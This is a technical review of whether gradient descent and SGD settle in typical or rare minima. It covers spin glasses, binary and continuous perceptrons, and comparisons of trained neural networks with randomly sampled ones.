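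The share of unstable spins changes at the rate

dq/dt = −1 − c p(0) + (σ²/2) p′(0).

Without spreading, q reaches zero in a finite time and leaves a density that rises linearly from zero, much like the density in the simulations. With spreading, some spins just above zero fall back below it, and this return flow grows with the slope of the density at zero. When the slope approaches 2/σ², or 0.5, the return flow nearly cancels the effect of the flips, and the last unstable spins disappear extremely slowly.

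Descent stops sooner in a finite system because once the intercept is around 1/√N, less than one spin drifts back per flip, and unstable spins soon run out. An intercept of 2/√N would be 0.063 for 1,000 spins and 0.028 for 5,000, close to the measured values. Horner later simulated up to 22,500 spins and fitted an intercept of 1.4N^(−0.46), which also goes to zero as N goes to infinity.

The equation describes the mechanism only roughly and cannot predict the final state. Eastham and colleagues chose c by hand, trying 4 and 8, and a constant drift for all spins contradicts the fixed total of −2λᵢ. Horner showed that a constant drift causes more trouble at late times, when the intercept disappears but the energy falls without limit. The good agreement therefore depends on when the calculation is stopped.

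A drift that grows near zero field avoids this problem. If the final density rises as λ^a, the spreading pushes spins back towards zero field at a rate that only a drift proportional to a/λ can balance. Horner's simulations showed a drift of this form, and his simplest approximation gives a = 1, a linear rise. Nearly unstable spins are therefore driven away from zero field much more strongly than the original equation assumed.

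### The order of the flips

Each step of descent in this model flips one unstable spin, and a rule determines which one. A greedy rule flips the most unstable spin, and a reluctant rule flips the least unstable. *Interpolating Greedy and Reluctant Algorithms* describes a random rule between these two, with an adjustable preference for large or small drops in energy.

In *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Erba, Behrens and colleagues (2024) compared the rules on systems of up to 40,000 spins and extrapolated the final energies to infinite size. The table lists their results beside Horner's. The ground-state energy is −0.763.

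| Procedure | Erba and colleagues | Horner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy descent | −0.723 | −0.730 |
| Descent with random choices | −0.726 | −0.729 |
| Reluctant descent | −0.764 | not tested |
| Slow simulated annealing | not tested | −0.758 |
| Repeated tapping | not tested | −0.759 |

The small disagreements in the first two rows probably come from the extrapolation, since energies approach their limits slowly as the number of spins grows. Horner's fit for random choices has a limit of −0.729 but gives −0.700 at 5,000 spins, which matches the energy that Eastham and colleagues observed.

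The reluctant result is more surprising. Earlier studies with at most 1,000 spins had put the final energy near −0.746, but in larger systems it is consistent with the ground state energy, within an uncertainty of 0.001. The local fields support this, because their density in the ground state rises from zero with a slope of 0.60, and only the reluctant runs seem to approach that slope. The other two rules give steeper slopes. The evidence is still an extrapolation, with only 64 runs at the largest size. The reluctant rule is also slower, with the number of flips growing as N² rather than as N under the other rules.

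As with the two Ising chains, the minima are the same in every case and only the basins differ. If reluctant descent does reach the ground state energy, it ends where the complexity is zero, which means the number of minima there does not grow exponentially with N. Almost all starting points would then lead to those minima, whereas almost none do under the greedy rule.

Erba and colleagues also studied rules that update all the spins at once, which they consider closer to gradient descent. One such rule flips every spin with a field below −κ. At κ = 0 it ends up alternating between two states with energy near zero, but with a small positive κ it settles close to the ground state energy. It can stop with some spins still slightly unstable, so its endpoints need not be minima. Because the updates are simultaneous, the team could extend their method of counting starting points backward to a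 system where every spin interacts with every other. But they could follow only about ten steps back, and they regard the extrapolation to the ground state energy as weak evidence.

### Repeated tapping

A single descent may be an unfair test of a hypothesis about gentle tapping. Tapping a spin glass means flipping some randomly chosen spins, running descent again, and repeating the process. Eastham and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dean and Lefèvre in which a flat average over minima correctly predicted the form of the energy distribution under tapping, but in their own tapping simulations the intercept never grew towards the typical value. They called the agreement on energy an intriguing problem, and suggested that the number of minima accessible to the dynamics might depend on energy in a similar way to the total number.

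Horner tested the energies more closely. If tapping acts like a temperature, the flat average gives each energy e a weight exp(N[Σ(e) − be]), where b depends on the tapping strength. With a parabolic complexity Σ(e), changing the tapping strength should move the peak of this distribution without changing its width. But in systems of 2,500 spins, the width (multiplied by √N) varied between 0.157 and 0.263.

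That alone is not a strong objection, because the true complexity is not a parabola. In de Chirico and Leuzzi's corrected count, which allows for correlations between minima, the slope of the complexity rises from 0.83 at an energy of −0.672 to about 4.0 at −0.765. The average width over that range would be about 0.17, similar to what Horner measured. Two of his results are harder to explain, because a flat average allows only one width at each energy. Flipping 5% of the spins per tap and flipping 17.5% gave almost the same central energy, about −0.751 and −0.750, but widths of 0.263 and 0.188. Some of the extra width at 5% might come from runs that had not yet settled.

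Horner also found that the intercept after tapping was far below the 0.18 that the flat average gives near −0.76. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.18 comes from the uncorrected count, and −0.76 is well below the energy where that count is reliable. It is also very close to the ground-state energy, where the intercept should vanish anyway. The local-field test is much more convincing for single descents at −0.7 than for tapped states.

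### What carries over to smooth losses

This failure depends partly on the spins being discrete. An arrangement counts as a minimum if none of the N single-spin flips lowers its energy, even if dozens of pair flips would. On a smooth loss, a stationary point is a saddle if a small combined change in the parameters lowers the loss, and the count is meant to exclude saddles. Baule and colleagues point out that the arrangements stable against two flips are a subset of those stable against one. Counting that smaller set might describe the endpoints of descent better.

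The order of flips has no exact equivalent in gradient descent either, because gradient descent with infinitely small steps follows a single path from each starting point. Still, the spin glass suggests that the choice of algorithm could matter more than one would expect from soft-sphere packings, where it has only a small effect on final energies.

The drift may not need discrete variables. In phase retrieval, every gradient step changes all n outputs, and the data points with the steepest losses influence its direction most. Descent could therefore leave fewer data points in precarious positions than a typical minimum has. Maillard and colleagues saw no such difference in their label distributions, but it might be small. In the spin glass, about 5% of spins have fields below 0.2 in typical minima at −0.7, compared with roughly 2% in the minima that descent reaches. That difference is easy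 to see because it lies at a sharp edge.

Phase retrieval has no such edge, but at some data points the output y is close enough to zero that a small change in the parameters can switch its sign. Comparing the predicted and simulated densities of these points would be the closest equivalent to a local-field test.

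## Perceptrons and neural networks that fit their training data

In phase retrieval and the spin glasses, descent can get stuck at a high value of the loss. Many neural networks, by contrast, have far more parameters than data points, and training reduces their training error to zero from almost any random start. A huge number of parameter settings have zero training error, and they can behave very differently on new data. We can still ask whether training ends in a common kind of setting or a rare one.

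In this section, a solution is a parameter setting with zero training error, and a typical solution is the kind we would almost certainly get by drawing at random from all solutions. If the weights are discrete, each solution counts once, but if they are continuous, solutions fill whole regions, and each region counts in proportion to its volume. Volumes in high dimension differ as enormously as numbers of minima do. A region that is 1% narrower than another in each of 10,000 directions has only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of its volume. Unlike a count, volume also depends on how we draw the weights, for example evenly from a box or from the bell curve used to set their starting values.

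### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. In the binary perceptron, each of the N weights is +1 or −1. The data are αN random patterns of +1s and −1s with random labels, and a solution is a set of weights that gives every pattern its label.

A random choice of weights gets each pattern right with probability one half, so the average number of solutions is 2^((1 − α)N), which grows exponentially with N for every α below 1. But according to *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024), solutions typically exist only up to α ≈ 0.83, which is called the capacity. Between 0.83 and 1, the average comes entirely from rare data sets, so the annealed count is badly wrong.

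Below the capacity, almost every solution is isolated. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) reviews calculations showing that a typical solution and the one nearest to it differ in a fixed fraction of the weights, however many weights there are.

A rough estimate shows why. Take N = 10,001 and α = 0.5. At a typical solution, at least about 80 patterns are correct by the smallest possible margin, a sum of 1 in the right direction. Flipping one weight changes every sum by 2, so it makes each of these patterns wrong with probability about one half. All 80 stay correct with probability about 2⁻⁸⁰, or 10⁻²⁴, and there are only about 10,000 weights to try.

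Flipping several weights at once can reach another solution only if we flip enough of them. If we flip k of the N weights at random, the probability that every pattern stays correct is roughly exp(−0.6α√(kN)), and there are about exp(k + k log(N/k)) ways to choose the k weights. When k/N is small enough, there are too few choices to make up for the low probability. At α = 0.5, this estimate implies that any other solution differs in at least a few tenths of a percent of the weights.

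An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should therefore have great difficulty finding such a solution. In several related puzzles, the best known algorithms fail once only isolated solutions remain. But fast algorithms do solve the binary perceptron at lower values of α. Baldassi and colleagues report that the solutions these algorithms find usually have many others nearby. The margins by which these solutions classify the patterns correctly also follow a different distribution from the one calculated for typical solutions. The local fields in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model showed a similar mismatch.

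### Local entropy

Theorists use local entropy to find these unusual solutions by calculation. A solution's local entropy is the logarithm of the number of other solutions within a chosen distance, divided by N. Theorists give more weight to solutions with high local entropy, rather than drawing all solutions with equal probability.

Suppose there are 10³⁰⁰ isolated solutions and 10²⁰⁰ clustered ones, each with 10¹⁵⁰ solutions nearby. A uniform random draw would pick a clustered solution about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. If we instead weight each solution by the number of solutions in its neighbourhood, including itself, the clustered solutions have a total weight of 10³⁵⁰ and the isolated ones only 10³⁰⁰, so the draw almost always picks a clustered one. In general, if exp(NΣ(s)) solutions have local entropy s and each gets the weight exp(yNs), the draw picks solutions with the s that maximizes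 Σ(s) + ys. The term ys has the same role as the logarithm of basin volume in the formula for where descent ends.

Calculations of this kind show that the binary perceptron has wide clusters containing exponentially many solutions, though these are an exponentially small share of the total. Because the theorist chooses the weight y, the calculations do not show that an algorithm will find these clusters.

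The evidence that algorithms depend on the clusters comes mainly from the values of α at which the algorithms fail. As α increases, the wide clusters break up at a threshold below the capacity, called the local entropy transition. According to Baldassi and colleagues, even the most efficient algorithms cannot find solutions beyond this threshold, although isolated solutions still exist there. The algorithms that come closest to it are designed to look for regions dense in solutions.

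### A proof that an efficient algorithm finds rare solutions

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that a wide cluster of solutions exists when α is small and that a fast algorithm reaches it. They call two solutions adjacent if they differ in one weight. A cluster contains all the solutions connected to one another by a chain of adjacent solutions.

They studied the ordinary perceptron and a symmetric version, in which every pattern's sum must lie between −κ√N and κ√N. In the symmetric version, if α is small enough, there is almost certainly a cluster containing two solutions that differ in every weight. In the ordinary version, if α is small enough, the cluster contains two solutions that differ in at least 99% of the weights. The same is true for any other share below 100%, but how small α must be depends on the share. In both versions, an algorithm whose running time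 grows as N² almost certainly ends in such a cluster.

The algorithm sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then takes a small block of the remaining weights and sets each one to the value that helps the most patterns. It repeats this with further blocks, but counts only the patterns that are worst satisfied so far. To prove that the resulting solutions are connected, Abbe and colleagues change one of the arbitrary weights, run the algorithm again, and construct a chain of solutions between the two results.

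Other mathematicians had already proved that almost all solutions of the symmetric version are isolated, even at small α. The wide cluster therefore contains an exponentially small share of the solutions, but the algorithm ends there almost every time. This is a proven case of a search reliably finding atypical solutions, though the search uses a majority vote rather than gradient descent. Abbe and colleagues believe the cluster is equally rare in the ordinary version but did not prove it.

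The proof covers very little of the range of α in which solutions exist. The largest α it allows appears to be a constant in the definition of the algorithm. For the ordinary perceptron that constant is 0.0001, compared with a capacity of 0.83. For the symmetric version with κ = 1, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with a capacity of 1.82.

Some solutions have a margin, meaning they satisfy a stricter limit than they need to. Abbe and colleagues also proved that at any α, almost all of these solutions lie in clusters that span a fixed share of the weights. For example, in the symmetric version with κ = 1 and N = 10,000, the limit on each sum is 100. If a solution keeps every sum within 0.9√N, or 90, then flipping five weights changes each sum by at most 10, so every arrangement within five flips is also a solution. At α = 0.5, solutions with this margin are on average about 10¹⁶⁸ times rarer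 than solutions in general. A procedure that favours wide margins therefore ends up in rare, well-connected regions even if it doesn't count neighbouring solutions.

### Perceptrons with continuous weights

The binary perceptron has no gradient to follow, because each weight can take only two values. Baldassi and colleagues therefore also studied a perceptron with continuous weights on a sphere, which may get patterns wrong by up to a fixed amount. Each pattern then acts as an obstacle at a random point on the sphere, and the weights must keep a minimum distance from every obstacle, like a particle in a packing.

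This model also has wide, flat regions of solutions that make up a very small share of the total volume. In simulations, common training algorithms tended to end in these regions whenever they existed, so training again favoured atypical solutions.

Unlike the binary model, this one remained solvable after the wide regions broke up. The algorithms seemed to keep finding solutions almost to the capacity, which Baldassi and colleagues could calculate only approximately. They attribute this continued success to the typical solutions, which have other solutions at every distance. The isolation of typical solutions in the binary model therefore comes from its discrete weights, but training favours wide regions in both models.

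### Comparing trained networks with random ones

In larger neural networks, many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the output. Researchers therefore usually compare how trained and random networks behave on new data rather than comparing their parameters.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions directly. They trained a network from a million random starts to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few data points at each step. They recorded the labels that each trained network gave to 100 test images, and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of labels as a different function. The share of runs that end in a function measures the size of its basin of attraction.

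They also needed to know how often a random network that fits the training data computes each function. With 10,000 training images, random guessing would never find a network that fits, so they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other training algorithms, network designs and data sets, and concluded that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like random sampling from the networks that fit the training data.

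This agreement is impressive, but it tests only a few aspects of the function. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so matching the probabilities of whole functions mostly means matching the error rate on each difficult image. Two procedures could match those error rates and still reach very different parameters. The agreement is also inexact. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random draws misclassified 1.61%. With a million samples of each, that gap is far too large to be chance, but it could come from SGD or from the infinite-width approximation.

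An idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, agreed less well with random sampling. The functions it found in ten million samples account for only 77.5% of the random draws. Mingard and colleagues suggested that the tiny steps might be the reason. If so, the good match for ordinary SGD would be weaker evidence about the gradient descent that theorists usually analyse, which also takes infinitely small steps.

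### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by redrawing every weight at random until the network classified all its training images correctly, a method they call "guess and check". According to the volume hypothesis, networks that generalise well occupy far more volume in weight space than networks that generalise badly. If so, random guessing should find good networks without gradient descent.

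The number of random guesses needed to fit the training data rises very quickly with the amount of data. Randomly guessing between two classes labels all of 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries, and all of 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. The slides for *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on this work by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describe experiments with 2 to 32 training images and LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The random networks that fit the training images did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD.

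However, Chiang and colleagues only compared networks with similar training loss. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still differ in loss, because the loss also depends on how confident they are. They first rescaled the weights, since multiplying them by a large number would make a correct network look more confident. They acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without sorting the networks by loss, because most randomly found networks have a higher loss. Their result therefore does not show that SGD reaches typical solutions, because SGD could still favour solutions with unusually low loss.

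Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that its large starting weights cut SGD's training short. They collected 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights were drawn between −1 and 1, the average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random networks. With weights this large, the outputs are probabilities close to 0 or 1 from the start, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as SGD classifies the training images correctly, and training effectively stops. With the standard method, which sets smaller starting weights based on the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the random networks' accuracy hardly changed.

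Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted all the training images. Further training almost always improved the networks' accuracy on new images, so SGD was moving from typical solutions towards a rarer kind. The rarer solutions also had larger margins, meaning that an image had to change more before its classification changed.

Making the networks wider increased the advantage of SGD. The accuracy of random networks and the chance that a random network fits stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made random networks worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. In matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices, random solutions instead provably generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

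### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments by Mingard and colleagues and by Peleg and Hein differ in several ways:

| | Mingard and colleagues | Peleg and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10,000 | 16 |
| Network | two hidden layers of 1,024 units | LeNet |
| Random networks | infinite-width approximation | drawn directly |
| End of training | first pass with no training errors | after 60 passes |
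| Average test accuracy with SGD | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Average test accuracy of random networks | 98.4% | 82.8% |

The amount of data probably matters most. A network that misclassifies 5% of all images has a 44% chance of fitting 16 random training images but only about a 10⁻²²³ chance of fitting 10,000. Many mediocre networks can fit 16 images, so SGD could do much better than a random draw from the networks that fit. Almost none of them can fit 10,000, so SGD and random sampling could both reach high accuracy even if they favour different solutions.

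Longer training explains less of the disagreement between the two studies. Mingard and colleagues still found a close match between SGD and random sampling when they trained with a variant of SGD for 64 more passes through the data after the networks had fit every training example. Peleg and Hein found that even after a single pass, networks trained with SGD generalised better than random networks with the same normalised loss.

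Width does not seem to explain the disagreement either. SGD's advantage over random networks grew with width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but Mingard and colleagues found no such advantage in layers of 1,024 units. The distribution from which the random networks' weights are drawn also matters little. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the classifications.

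To determine whether gradient descent settles in typical or rare minima, researchers would need an unbiased sample of the finite networks that fit thousands of images. Guess and check cannot produce one, and the Gaussian process avoids the problem by assuming infinite width.

### When typical solutions generalise

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that a network picked at random from all those that fit the training data within a small tolerance can generalise well if a smaller network could have produced the data. They considered ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, with continuous weights limited to a fixed range.

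The proof gives a lower bound on the fraction of weight space filled by networks that compute the right function. Suppose a network with w units per layer computes that function, and we embed it in a larger one with W units in each of D layers. The w useful units in each layer must have nearly the right incoming weights, including weights close to zero from the spare units. This restricts roughly wW weights per layer, or wWD in total, and leaves the other weights free. If each restricted weight must lie in a fraction 1/Q of its range, the good networks fill at least about Q^(−wWD) of the total volume.

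On the other hand, a network that is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs fits n training points with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than exp(−εn). On average, then, the bad networks that fit occupy less than this share of the volume. The good networks outweigh them once εn exceeds wWD log Q, so a random network that fits probably has an error rate of at most about

wWD log Q / n.

A network of this size has about W²D weights, so when w is much smaller than W, the bound is much lower than one based on the total number of weights. But the logarithm can be large, because small errors in early layers may grow in later ones. Suppose a small network with 10 units in each of 3 layers sits inside one with 1,000 units in each of 10 layers, which has about 9 million weights. With 10 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the general formula gives log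 Q ≈ 72, and the bound is uninformative unless there are more than 7 million data points. Madhow and Wang obtain better bounds when the small network is less sensitive to changes in its weights.

They also proved a version for data with wrong labels. A small network can fit a wrong label by adding a narrow spike around that data point, which leaves its output unchanged nearly everywhere else. The error bound grows with the number of wrong labels and with the width W, so it is useful only if wrong labels are rare compared with 1/W.

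The theorem shows that typical solutions can generalise without help from the training algorithm. Rare solutions with wide margins also generalise well, so good accuracy after training is weak evidence of whether training favours rare solutions or samples solutions evenly.

### Solutions that generalise badly

Some solutions of large networks generalise badly, and SGD can reach them from certain starting points. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on several altered copies of each image, giving every copy a random label. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the standard network ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy with or without the first stage. Its accuracy on new images was 84.8% from an ordinary random start,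 but 56.0% when it was first trained on random labels.

The second stage of training moved the weights by only about 0.21 of their final size, compared with 0.95 from a random start. SGD therefore found a solution near its starting point, as gradient descent did from specially prepared states in some of the mixed spherical spin glasses.

Liu and colleagues' result shows that the solution SGD finds depends on where it starts, unlike the solution an ideal random sampler would draw. This result does not refute the volume hypothesis for random starts, because an ordinary random start would almost never produce weights that fit random labels. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how much volume the bad solutions occupy.

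Common changes to training largely removed the effect of the bad starting point. When Liu and colleagues altered the training images at random and penalised large weights, accuracy was 94.7% from a random start and 94.2% after first training on random labels. With momentum alone, the accuracies were 89.2% and 89.0%. With these changes, the weights moved much further from the bad starting point. The penalty on large weights also changes the loss, so a comparison with random solutions would have to include the penalty when defining which solutions are typical.

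### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for large networks, but we can try to measure the region around a trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define this region as all the points we can reach from the trained weights along a straight line without changing the network's predictions by more than a small amount. They measure its volume under the distribution of starting weights, which gives the chance that randomly drawn starting weights lie inside it.

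Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by choosing random directions and measuring how far the region extends in each. In a network with N weights, the estimate raises each distance to the power N, so a few long directions can contain nearly all the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. They therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. This gave much larger estimates, but the true volumes could be larger still.

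For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a chance of one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or a factor of nearly 10¹² per parameter. The network could still be typical, since every other network that predicts text equally well might have a region just as small. To judge whether it is typical, we need to compare solutions.

Scherlis and Belrose compared two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned copy generalised worse, and the region where it settled had a smaller estimated volume. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, though the errors in such estimates are unknown and could be very large.

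The comparison covers only one region of each kind, so even exact volumes would not give the total volume of either kind. Bad solutions could have smaller regions but be numerous enough to fill more of the space.

The region around a solution also differs from its basin of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose show this for a bowl-shaped loss with different curvatures in different directions. In a direction with curvature h, gradient descent multiplies the spread of starting points by exp(−ht) after time t. If the curvatures are 1 and 10 and the spreads start equal, the spread in the flatter direction is about 90 times the spread in the steeper one at t = 0.5. A random sampler weighted toward low loss would give a ratio of only about 3. They therefore think SGD probably does not sample individual parameter settings in proportion to how well they fit. They consider it more plausible that the chance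 of ending in each region is proportional to the region's volume.

Testing that would require the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this volume from the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the starting weights change the final weights.
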